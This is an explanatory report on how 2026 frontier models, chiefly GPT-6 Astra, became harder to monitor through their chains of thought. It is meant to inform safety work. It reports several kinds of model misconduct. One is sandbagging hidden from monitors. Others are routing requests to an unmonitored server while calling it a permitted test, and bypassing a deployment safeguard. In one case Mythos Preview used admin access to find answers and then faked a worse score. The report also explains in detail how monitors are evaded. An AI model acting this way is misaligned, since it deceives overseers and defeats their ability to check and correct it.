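Redwood estimated that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours of one person's time, and that developing a reasonably reliable way to prevent it should have taken a couple of person-weeks. These estimates deserve some caution, because Redwood called its account of what went wrong inside Anthropic wild speculation. It also praised Anthropic for reporting the incidents and didn't consider them typical of how carefully the company handles the parts of its safety plan that it relies on more. Still, the August report confirmed the central complaint, since leaks had appeared in models released after the first discoveries.

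According to Webull, a trading platform that carried a news summary of the report, Anthropic's new controls are meant to bring the rate below 0.1%. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%, a reviewer would need to examine about 3,000 random episodes and find no exposure. If all the leaks came from one type of task or one stage of training, the reviewer would do better to sample each type and stage separately.

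### OpenAI's graders

In the article that criticised Anthropic, Redwood congratulated OpenAI on "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' chains of thought free from optimisation. OpenAI then disclosed that it hadn't entirely succeeded. It had built a system to detect when training exposes the chain of thought, run it on past training, and found that AI graders had been able to read the reasoning of several recent models. Neither OpenAI nor Redwood, a well-informed outside group, had discovered this by reading the models' transcripts.

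Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account of the damage. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of training attempts. OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had a substantial effect and offered three kinds of evidence.

The first was a comparison between a grader that could see the reasoning and one that couldn't. They agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly, so seeing the reasoning made no obvious difference to the scores.

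OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. The company repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, which left the score unchanged, but did not do so for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI tested how much grading of the chain of thought it takes to change what a model writes. Various amounts of this training did not change the properties OpenAI measured. All but one of the experiments graded the chain of thought in more samples than had been graded by accident in training any released model.

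Redwood mostly agreed with the analysis. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have added about deploying these models. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for OpenAI's measurements to detect.

Redwood illustrated this with a hypothetical case. The model mentions a misaligned goal of seeking power in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader scores, and the grader lowers its score only for those attempts. The model gradually learns not to mention the goal, but its monitorability score stays the same because the rest of its reasoning hasn't changed. OpenAI's comparison of graders wouldn't reveal the penalty either. Two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree on, say, 3% of attempts anyway, which would hide a difference of 1%, let alone 0.1%.

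In that case the pressure would fall on 1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error. Frontier training runs are so large that even a tiny share can amount to a lot of training. Redwood guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, and 0.0015% of that is 150 million. Its reviewer argued that even the scaled-down amount could exceed the training in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability degrades. Correcting the arithmetic weakens that comparison, and outsiders can't check it because OpenAI treats the scale of its training as commercially sensitive.

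The reviewer thought it plausible but unlikely, tentatively giving it a 3% probability, that the exposure had taught the models to stop mentioning power-seeking goals or other worrying things. OpenAI's staff, who may well have read enough transcripts to know, told Redwood that they also considered this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

The evidence is also more convincing to readers who trust OpenAI. Redwood found that the case looks very reasonable if the details OpenAI left out favour its conclusion, but that the post is "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumes the company selected its evidence to persuade. OpenAI strengthened its case by showing Redwood a draft and adding answers to Redwood's most important questions.

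### Can a developer train the damage away?

If training can make a chain of thought less informative, it might also make one more informative. One approach is to reward the model when a monitor can judge its behaviour correctly from the transcript. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that MacDermott and colleagues had earlier found that the improvements from this approach can be limited or fail to carry over to other monitors.

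*Monitorability Is Trainable* tests a method that uses no monitor. It trains the model to increase the mutual information between its chain of thought *C* and its output *Y*, which measures how much reading one reduces uncertainty about the other:

*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*)

Here *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the chain of thought, and *H*(*Y* | *C*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a coding agent is equally likely to fix the program or edit the test, the uncertainty is one bit. If the transcript always makes clear which one the agent will do, reading it removes that whole bit. The method concentrates on the least informative transcripts. It uses no task reward, so this training does not reward the model for cheating successfully.

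A model could also raise the score by inventing a code, for example by starting its reasoning with "So" whenever it was about to cheat. This would not help a monitor that couldn't interpret the code. The method therefore penalises associations between reasoning and output that the original model didn't have.

This might be useful to a developer that discovers a leak after training. Its limitation for an auditor, which the paper partly acknowledges, is that the shared information helps only if it is relevant and a reader can extract it. A transcript can predict exactly which line of a test the agent will edit without mentioning why. Such training also means that the developer has once again optimised the transcript, although for a better purpose.

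### Why the training history matters more to an audit than to a monitor

In its review of OpenAI, Redwood described a hypothetical model that has learned not to mention a bad goal. The model probably still writes out its plans when it tries to do damage, because the training never penalised those plans. A monitor that watches for harmful actions would work about as well as before, but an auditor who reads transcripts to find out whether the model has bad goals would have lost the evidence.

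In its risk update, Anthropic writes that monitoring a model's reasoning isn't a reliable way to detect harmful intentions in general. The company makes a weaker claim, that Mythos Preview probably can't do sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about a topic without the topic appearing in its text. Leaked training episodes do little to undermine this claim, as long as the model needs the text to do the reasoning.

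But Anthropic also argues that a model with pervasive bad goals would probably have given itself away during the alignment assessment, because it wasn't good enough at keeping secrets. That argument is weaker if the leaks made the model better at keeping secrets, which they may have done. Anthropic had only moderate confidence in the argument in April, and its later view of the damage gives less reason for confidence.

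Developers can reduce the pressure that their own oversight creates. Anthropic says it keeps its training monitors, audits and deployment monitoring out of the reward. When one of them reveals a problem, staff build a separate, simple test that recreates it, then develop a fix against that test using a third set of data. The original audit can then show whether the fix works beyond that test, much as held-back exam questions show whether a model has just memorised the answers. Some pressure remains because Anthropic still acts on what the audits find.

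A complete assurance about the chain of thought would have to cover every reward calculation in a training run, the outputs that graders had to read, and the transcripts inherited from earlier models. Logs and automatic checks can cover the reward calculations, which are also the part addressed by OpenAI's September guideline that automated graders should not see the reasoning. Redwood warned against focusing too much on preventing accidental grading of the reasoning, because inheritance and spillover from graded outputs could easily have a larger effect than the small share that was graded by accident.

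Nobody has a comparable check for those. Repeating the training without one source of pressure, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 Instant, gives the clearest answer, but it is expensive and covers only that source. A developer would also have to rebuild the model's starting data to rule out inherited habits.

An auditor therefore usually has to treat the training history as partly unknown, which makes a clean transcript even weaker evidence. Reading more transcripts from the same model doesn't help, because the same training shaped all of them. To find out whether the model has learned to leave things out of its transcripts, the auditor needs evidence that was not itself a target of training. This could come from the model's behaviour in new situations or from its activations, if the developer has kept those out of the reward too.

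## How far did monitorability fall in 2026, and why?

Doubts about a model's training history would matter less if tests showed that monitors could still learn what they need from its transcripts. OpenAI has run such tests since 2025, and GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on most of them. The results show fairly clearly how Astra's transcripts changed, but the cause is much less certain, and critics dispute OpenAI's explanation.

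### How OpenAI scores monitorability

In December 2025 OpenAI published 13 evaluations of monitorability, covering 24 environments. In each one, a model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. OpenAI then compares the monitor's answer with the truth. The evaluations use three designs:

- An intervention test changes something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and asks the monitor whether the change influenced the model's answer.
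- A process test uses a problem with only a few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems. Human experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to tell which steps the model took.
- An outcome-property test asks the monitor about something OpenAI can check in the finished work, such as whether the model hacked its reward.

Two rates go into the score. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of runs with the behaviour that the monitor flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of runs without it that the monitor clears. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) gives the formula:

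g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The name comes from the geometric mean of the two rates, which is the square root of their product, so squaring the mean gives the product.

Suppose a coding agent cheats in 10 of 100 runs. A monitor catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 honest runs. Its TPR is 0.8 and its TNR is 0.9, so it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every run catches every cheat but clears no honest runs, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that flags nothing also scores 0, although it is right 90% of the time. A monitor that guesses by coin flip scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

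The score treats both kinds of error alike, which may not suit a particular user. A monitor with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.8 would also score 0.72. If 1,000 runs in a million were bad, it would miss 100 of them instead of 200, but it would raise about 200,000 false alarms instead of 100,000. An auditor with a few hundred runs to read might prefer this monitor, but a team that has to investigate every alarm would not.

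Intervention tests need corrections. Like Bürger and colleagues in their thyroid study, OpenAI scores the monitor relative to the share of answers that the hint can account for. According to *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), the metric also uses the geometric mean of two true negative rates.

Chance also affects the results. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI runs each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. If the intervention has no effect, the behaviour will still be more common with it about half the time. OpenAI originally kept all such problems, and so marked the monitor down for failing to detect an influence that didn't exist.

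The new method uses 18 runs from each group to decide whether the effect is large enough to trust, and the other 12 to calculate the score. For example, if the model gives the hinted answer in 3 of 18 runs without the hint and 9 of 18 with it, the difference is 33 percentage points. The threshold is 1.96 times the standard error of the difference, which here comes to about 29 points, so the method keeps the problem. If the model gave the hinted answer in only 7 of the 18 runs with the hint, the method would exclude the problem.

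This correction removed an apparent decline in the score on a sandbagging test as reinforcement learning went on in an earlier training run. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging, which left the monitor with little to detect. OpenAI used the corrected method for Astra, so the same error is unlikely to explain Astra's results.

### What OpenAI knew before Astra

The first results were encouraging. OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly easy to monitor, especially when they wrote longer chains of thought. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those that were given only actions and outputs. Reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce monitorability in two large training runs, and increased it early in training.

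OpenAI warned that this might not last. It had studied only two runs, and much larger ones could have a different effect. Limits on the length of reasoning would also encourage models to write less. And a larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more reasoning in its activations.

To study model size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of a hundred. It found that a smaller model reasoning at length could often match a larger one reasoning briefly, and would be easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra compute this takes a "monitorability tax". A developer can therefore regain some monitorability by using a smaller model, but competition and customers' bills both discourage it. OpenAI trained each model only once, so differences between training runs may have affected the comparison.

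### What changed in Astra's transcripts

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with Sol using three monitors, each with a different view of the runs. It plots the scores against text length and calls the overall result a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability.

| What the monitor saw besides the task | Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for longer chains of thought |
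| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Chain of thought, actions and outputs | Lower at most lengths |

These tests did not encourage Astra to evade the monitor. Sol monitored both models, which keeps the comparison simple but might slightly favour Sol if a model can interpret its own style more easily than another model's.

Most of the gap in monitorability comes from Astra writing less in its chain of thought. Astra more often left its chain of thought empty or nearly empty, and its shorter chains of thought often omitted the evidence a monitor needed. On three sets of tests (secret side tasks, impossible coding tasks, and health questions with missing evidence), the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length.

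How far monitorability fell therefore depends on whether OpenAI compares the models at the same reasoning length or at the same effort setting. In a made-up example, both models score 0.4 with 300 tokens of reasoning and 0.7 with 3,000, so they don't differ at equal lengths. But if Astra writes 300 tokens at medium effort and Sol writes 3,000, Astra scores 0.3 lower. OpenAI reports something similar at medium effort, where Astra's chains of thought were much shorter and it scored lower in almost every environment. Comparing equal lengths helps explain the fall, but a safety team has to monitor the reasoning that the model actually writes.

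Length doesn't fully explain the difference between the models. Even when Astra wrote as much as Sol, it remained harder to monitor on tests of destructive actions and on health questions that included a patient's opinion. In these cases, the added information shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. Earlier models did the same in the hint experiments.

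On the impossible coding tasks, Astra was also harder to monitor at short lengths. OpenAI attributes this mainly to the monitor's boundary between suspicious and innocent work, and partly to Astra's choice of words. Sol tended to describe a workaround openly as bypassing a constraint, whereas Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code organisation. OpenAI says this is consistent with more motivated reasoning but isn't necessarily deliberate concealment. An auditor would find it harder to tell from Astra's transcripts whether the model knew it was cheating.

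Astra's better score with the action-only monitor is less reassuring than it looks. OpenAI highlights five environments with especially large improvements:

- In two, Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the added information, which is a real improvement.
- On the secret side tasks, both models passed on the same confidential figures, but Astra hid them less skilfully. OpenAI says its intent to hide them was no lower.
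- In the other two, the monitor had made mistakes about Sol, so the difference tells us little about Astra.

The full-context results matter most for OpenAI's current practice, because its live monitor for Astra also reads the full context. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends that developers report "uplift", the improvement in a monitor's performance when it can read the chain of thought as well as the actions. To use invented figures, if a monitor scored 0.4 on Sol from actions alone and 0.8 from the full context, the uplift would be 0.4. If it scored 0.5 and 0.7 on Astra, the uplift would be 0.2. Astra's real results also rose for actions alone and fell for the full context, so the chain of thought now adds less to what a monitor can learn from the actions.

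### Control over the chain of thought

A low monitorability score shows that information is missing from the chain of thought. In March 2026, OpenAI introduced a measure of CoT controllability, which is a model's ability to decide what its chain of thought contains. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, describes CoT-Control, the set of tasks used to measure it.

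Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning. For instance, the model may have to reason entirely in lowercase, or reason about a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction. Korbak, Carroll and Baker compare the test to a canary because it could give early warning that models are getting better at hiding their reasoning.

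In March, models were bad at controlling their own reasoning. OpenAI tested 13 models and reported scores between 0.1% and 15.4% for current frontier models. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher maximum of 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than a year old by then. When researchers told GPT-5.2 to avoid the word "XOR", it used the word several times, noted the mistake, and then used it four more times. The tested models were much better at controlling their final answers, with scores from 37.8% to 69.3%.

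Reinforcement learning seemed to make models worse at controlling their chain of thought. In one small open model that OpenAI tracked through training, the controllability score fell by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised scores by up to four percentage points. Korbak, Carroll and Baker concluded that controllability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time, but said they didn't know why it was low or whether it would stay low.

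METR (2026) found that a small amount of fine-tuning could raise controllability to 8.8%. That was still low, but METR suspected the models already had the ability because so little training was needed to raise it. METR warned that accidental optimization pressure might bring the ability out, but considered its own setup somewhat unrealistic because developers were unlikely to train for this ability directly.

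The OpenAI system card shows a large increase by September. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. The increase appeared in all three question sets and all eight types of instruction. OpenAI compares chains of similar length because a model has more chances to slip in a longer one. Even Astra followed the instruction less often as its chains of thought grew longer.

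The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a large increase with its own test. Astra followed the constraint in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. OpenAI's 60.9% comes from a different test, so it is not directly comparable with AISI's 93%.

What this shows about hidden reasoning depends on the problem. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra solved a physics problem while alternating capital and small letters throughout its reasoning, and every step is still readable. In another, Astra was told not to reason about a general-knowledge question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. The second example shows that the text can have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. It doesn't show that Astra was doing complicated reasoning that it left out of the text, because a model can recall a fact without working it out.

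Controllability is also an uncertain guide to monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the instruction and the monitoring test. A model that can write in lowercase on request may not be able to leave out a bad intention. But the earlier reassurance came from models failing even simple instructions, and Astra no longer reliably fails them.

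When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model sometimes escaped detection by monitors that could read only its chain of thought. OpenAI found no disguised reasoning, so it suggested that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need no written reasoning.

That conclusion may be too optimistic. A model could need text to complete a task without needing to reveal its purpose in that text, just as a dishonest bookkeeper can do sums on a notepad without writing down that she is stealing. The unreported influence of the patient's sex in the thyroid study was a harmless version of this problem.

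### Doing more without writing anything

AISI also measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any reasoning. It used competition problems and expressed the result as a time horizon, which is the time people need to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. According to the OpenAI system card, the horizon rose from 3.6 minutes for Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra, a more than eightfold increase in one generation.

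AISI cautions that the estimate may be too high because some of the problems or their solutions may have been in Astra's training data, in which case the model could have remembered answers instead of working them out. If this contamination had doubled the result, the true horizon would be about 15 minutes, still more than four times Sol's. OpenAI separately reports that the range of tasks Astra can do without a chain of thought has "greatly expanded", including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. The finding that Astra can do more without a chain of thought therefore doesn't depend on AISI's problems, although the estimated size of the increase does.

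Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found the result "extremely concerning". He wrote that Astra appeared able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". If a model no longer needs to write out mathematics that would take a person half an hour, some of the planning that used to appear in its transcripts may disappear too. It is hard to say how much, because planning a series of actions in an unfamiliar computer system is quite different from solving a maths problem.

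When Astra did write out its reasoning, AISI found that its style was more compressed than Sol's or GPT-5.5's, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. AISI could generally follow the reasoning and expected some of the unclear phrases to make sense in context. It also had preliminary evidence that the text became less readable in later turns of longer tasks.

Its testers also found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries they expected from OpenAI's interface were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. An outside auditor who depends on such summaries can lose most of the evidence even if the underlying reasoning is clear.

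AISI did not have time to test Astra's monitorability on agentic tasks. It found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra could use them to succeed and made no claim about its overall monitorability.

### Is this what more capable models do?

OpenAI thinks general capability explains much of the fall in monitorability. Astra needs written reasoning less and also tends to use it less. Pachocki attributes the greater ability to work without written reasoning to improved pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

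This could also help explain why models gained more control over their chain of thought. If a model needs its chain of thought to reach the answer, an instruction about wording interferes with its work, but a model that doesn't need it can write almost anything there and still answer correctly. OpenAI found that controllability and no-CoT capability had risen together, which fits this explanation. But both could have risen for some other reason, such as a change in training.

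If greater capability caused the decline, other companies' models should also be getting harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind called its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, "more challenging" to monitor than its predecessors, although it still considered the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns, particularly about its Mythos models. A cause unique to OpenAI is therefore less likely to explain the whole decline. However, the companies use different private tests, so nobody can tell from their reports whether the other models' monitorability fell as much as Astra's. Similar changes to training at all three companies could also explain the pattern.

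Critics accept that capability contributed to the decline but argue that the drop was too large and sudden for capability alone to explain. One commentator guessed that general ability would have raised Astra's no-CoT maths horizon to between five and nine minutes, which would leave a further three- to sixfold increase unexplained. The critics also point out that much of the monitorability was lost on tests where the reasoning could count against the model, such as those involving destructive actions or secret side tasks.

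The evidence for a break in the trend is mixed. A guess about one model is a weak baseline, and the number that looks most surprising may be affected by contamination. Controllability also started to rise before Astra. The odds that a model followed the instruction rose about elevenfold from GPT-5.5 Thinking to Sol, and about eightfold from Sol to Astra. By that measure, Astra's jump was no larger than the one before it, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

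The critics' better argument is about how controllability changed during training. In March, reinforcement learning appeared to reduce it, but OpenAI says that Astra's controllability increased during reinforcement learning, unlike that of previous models. Greater capability alone doesn't explain why the same kind of training would now have the opposite effect. Either the training changed, or a model starting from Astra's level learns something different from the same training.

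What developers can do depends on the cause. If a particular training method or architecture caused most of the decline, OpenAI could change it in the next model. If monitorability falls as models become more capable, the decline will probably continue, and developers will need to accept transcripts that reveal less, pay for longer reasoning, or find other evidence. Korbak, who was studying the causes at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend, according to Transformer.

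### Training that rewards shorter or safer-looking reasoning

The most direct cause of Astra's lower scores is its shorter reasoning. A more capable model may finish sooner, and a developer can also encourage brevity to reduce costs and waiting times. OpenAI has not said how much each factor shortened Astra's reasoning. It had warned in 2025 that limits on length would reduce monitorability.

The distinction would matter to an auditor deciding whether to ask a model for longer reasoning. If the model writes little because it was trained to save tokens, longer reasoning might recover the missing information, and OpenAI's results at longer lengths suggest that it often would. If the model can answer without writing the information down, the extra text might be mostly padding or justification, as on the health questions that included a patient's opinion.

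OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there were no "significant direct CoT grading pressures" on Astra. This is believable, since the company had already built a system to detect accidental grading and disclosed what it found in earlier models. But the statement covers only significant direct pressure, so it doesn't rule out spillover from graded answers and messages.

Pachocki lists the mixing of reasoning with supervised messages as one cause of the fall in monitorability. If a cautious, reasonable tone carried over from those messages into the reasoning, that could explain why Astra tends to describe workarounds as ordinary coding, but OpenAI hasn't shown that this happened.

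Training data is another possible cause. Since 2025, researchers and companies have published a great deal about how monitors read chains of thought and what they look for. A model trained on recent web text could learn that its reasoning is monitored. Such knowledge can affect behavior, since models in the March experiments controlled their reasoning slightly better when told about monitoring. OpenAI also says it changed the composition of Astra's pretraining data to improve alignment.

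None of this shows that training on documents about monitoring made Astra harder to monitor. To find out, a developer could remove those documents from the data, train a comparable model, and run the same tests. Using a smaller model would cost less, but it might not be capable enough to use the information in the documents.

### The dispute over recurrent depth

The most public argument concerned Astra's recurrent depth, the looping of activations through the same layers. Models built this way are also called looped transformers. If *f* is the looped block of layers and *h*₀ is what enters it, then:

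*h*₁ = *f*(*h*₀), *h*₂ = *f*(*h*₁), …, *h*ᵣ = *f*(*h*ᵣ₋₁)

Here *r* is the number of passes. Only *h*ᵣ goes on to the remaining layers, which use it to produce the next token. Because each pass uses the same layers, the model gets more steps of computation without becoming larger.

Kahn explains that some researchers call the intermediate results "neuralese" because the model can process them but people can't read them. Besides lowering computing costs, the method makes it harder for competitors to copy a model's reasoning, since the reasoning never appears as text they could train on.

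Critics saw a link because looping would let a model do more without writing, and Astra had just become much better at working without writing. Peter Wildeford, policy director at the AI Policy Network, called OpenAI's use of the method "potentially reckless". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

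Pachocki replied that he wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting "a race into unmonitorability" (The Next Web, 2026). He wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That limit rules out looping hundreds of times before each token, which would make written reasoning largely unnecessary.

Looping could still have contributed. The relevant comparison for Astra's sudden change is Sol, whose depth OpenAI hasn't published, rather than GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the maths horizon grows when a model gets, say, 50% more steps before each token. Doubling the depth could more than double the horizon, because a few extra steps might be enough to complete a whole class of problems.

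In the system card, OpenAI said it was "quite confident" that changes in controllability were not "differentially due to any architectural changes". This denial covers only a model's control over its chain of thought, while looping would most directly affect what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that these two abilities had increased together, but ruling out a cause for one doesn't rule it out for the other. Pachocki's public denial was broader because it covered monitoring as a whole.

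The rise in Astra's controllability during reinforcement learning supports OpenAI's position. The number of layers or loops presumably stayed the same throughout that stage, so something the model learned must have contributed to the rise. But the architecture could still have played an indirect part, because a looped model has less need to use its chain of thought and might learn different habits from the same training.

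The Russian business site Инк later reported that an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra linked reduced transparency to capability, architectural decisions, training methods and efforts to save computing power. If the report is accurate, OpenAI now gives architecture more weight than it did in September. The two statements could still be compatible, because architecture might contribute to a decline over several generations without explaining Astra's jump in controllability. Инк also reports that, in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

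OpenAI could test the effect of looping by training two otherwise identical models, one with loops and one without. With some looped designs, it could also change the number of loops in a finished model and measure the effect on monitorability. Outside researchers can study publicly available looped models, as *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) does, but they can't run these experiments on Astra. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed that Astra is a looped transformer. They recommend that developers give qualified outsiders access to the raw chain of thought and relevant architectural details, so that they can check whether a model still needs to write its reasoning down.

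## What can an auditor miss when transcript and actions both look clean?

Even an auditor who can read a model's raw chain of thought and see all of its actions may not have enough evidence to judge the model. A good motive and a bad one can lead to the same action, as with the edited test, and a model can leave the bad motive out of its chain of thought.

### Why watching actions is not enough

Actions are good evidence of destructive behaviour. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra was instructed to attack a decoy server, and in some runs it also had information that a monitor was reading its chain of thought. Its chain of thought was much shorter in those runs, and some successful attacks at the highest effort settings contained none. A monitor with access only to the chain of thought missed some of the attacks, while one that also had access to Astra's actions caught them all, because a break-in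 is hard to mistake for ordinary work.

An auditor can miss sabotage that looks like permitted work. OpenAI gave Astra an ordinary coding task together with a secret one, such as disabling monitoring or moving protected model weights. A monitor that saw the full record and was quick to raise alarms missed almost nothing. But in one published run, Astra sent a model's requests to an unmonitored server while continuing real benchmark work, and it presented the change as a small, permitted test. The monitor saw the change but did not flag it. The action itself did not show that the test was unapproved.

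Some observations are ambiguous even to a careful reader of the full record:

| What the auditor observes | Innocent explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A low score on a test of dangerous skills | The model can't do better | The model is holding back |
| A safety experiment that goes wrong | An honest mistake | Quiet sabotage |
| Good conduct in a tempting situation | The model has good values | The model recognised a test |
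| A harmful act in a simulated setting | The model knew that nothing was real | The model would do the same to real people |

OpenAI gives poor work on safety research and on critical evaluations as examples of problems that monitoring actions alone can't settle. It says the chain of thought could help in such cases, so this is where a less informative chain of thought matters most.

### When a low score is deliberate

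Developers decide which safeguards a model needs partly by testing it for dangerous abilities. A model that deliberately underperforms on those tests could get weaker safeguards than it needs.

OpenAI tested whether its monitors would notice deliberate underperformance. It instructed Astra and Sol to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, or about 64 more wrong answers on a set of 400 questions. OpenAI knew that these errors were deliberate because it had also run the test without the instruction. In a real audit, a model that deliberately underperformed would do so every time, so auditors would have no full-effort score for comparison, and 68.9% would look like a weaker model's score.

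OpenAI then checked how many of the deliberately wrong answers a monitor could catch by reading the chain of thought. When the models were also told to avoid detection, a monitor built to look for sandbagging caught nearly all of Sol's cases but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On an internal software-engineering benchmark, it caught none of Astra's.

The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor reads the whole run, including the actions, but it caught almost no sandbagging on WMDP by either model, even when the models weren't trying to hide it. That isn't very surprising, since the only action on a multiple-choice question is to pick a letter. On the coding benchmark, it caught fewer than half of Astra's cases, and 2.1% when Astra was trying to avoid detection. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

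These tests measure an ability and don't show that Astra is inclined to use it. On WMDP, Astra hid its sandbagging when instructed to evade the monitor, but not when it only had information about the monitor. There also seems to be a limit on what it can hide. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve difficult maths problems while doing other coding work. The problems took between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and a monitor with the full record always detected the secret work. But deliberately answering a question wrongly takes almost no reasoning if you already know the answer, so sandbagging may be among the behaviours that Astra's chain of thought reveals least.

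Sandbagging could also distort the tests of monitorability. When OpenAI asked Astra to be less monitorable on impossible coding tasks, a monitor caught fewer of its hacks. Astra seemed unable to become more monitorable on request, but this is only partly reassuring, because a model that wanted to mislead its developer could behave normally during the tests and hide its reasoning only afterwards.

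Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a search for cases where the model sandbagged without being told to. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort. A researcher then read the 20 transcripts or segments that scored above a low threshold. In several of them, Mythos Preview had accepted a worse test score because it refused to cheat, which is desirable behavior.

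One of the 20 did involve something like sandbagging. The task was to train a model and submit its predictions, and Mythos Preview had used administrator access to find the correct answers. It could have submitted predictions with an error of almost zero, but it chose a version with an error of 0.89, reasoning that a perfect result would look suspicious. Both versions would have passed, so an auditor would have seen nothing unusual in the score alone. Anthropic notes that the model's stated motive was to avoid suspicion of cheating rather than to appear less capable.

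Anthropic found this case because the model wrote down its reasons. The grader could also detect odd actions, but a model that gave a few wrong answers without comment would probably have passed. One case in 1,000 is therefore closer to a count of visible sandbagging than to an estimate of all sandbagging.

### When good conduct may be a response to the test

A model, like a person, might behave better when it can tell it is being watched, so its good conduct in a test it recognises may not carry over to real work. Auditors usually look for signs of this recognition in the chain of thought, so their confidence in the other results depends on what the model writes there.

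Some of the evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol comes from a simulation of coding work inside OpenAI. The company took 54,218 past tasks, kept each conversation fixed up to the final turn, and had both models write a new final turn. Another model simulated the tools' responses. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, meaning conduct that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, which was 53% fewer than Sol's 73.

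OpenAI says it identified the misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought. A model that writes a shorter chain of thought might therefore be flagged less often for the same conduct, and OpenAI describes no adjustment for this. The effect is probably smaller for serious flags than for minor ones. OpenAI's published examples of Astra's serious misbehaviour include extracting a secret token from a running service and changing a deployment script to get past a safeguard, and the actions alone would reveal both. Detecting minor misbehaviour such as concealed uncertainty requires knowing what the model thought.

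In the same simulation, Astra's chain of thought showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models doing real work. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model showed evaluation awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The awareness visible in Astra's chain of thought therefore doesn't explain why it did better.

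Unwritten suspicions might. Critics of the system card have argued that a less talkative model can look less aware simply because it mentions its suspicions less often. If a model recognises a test in a share *a* of runs, and writes this down in a share *w* of those, then the auditor measures:

measured awareness = *a* × *w*

Astra's 9.6% could mean that it recognised 12% of the runs as tests and said so in 80% of them, or that it recognised 48% and said so in 20%. The measurement can't distinguish these cases. Since Astra generally writes less than Sol, the real increase in awareness may well be larger than 2.8% to 9.6%, unless Astra is unusually inclined to write about tests.

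OpenAI clarified its claims on 9 September, six days after the release. It now calls reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model "verbalized metagaming", to stress that OpenAI is measuring only what the model writes. It also separated this from "oversight gaming", in which a model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the test result. GPT-5.4 Thinking identifies these cases by reading the chain of thought, and OpenAI acknowledges that this can't establish what caused the behaviour.

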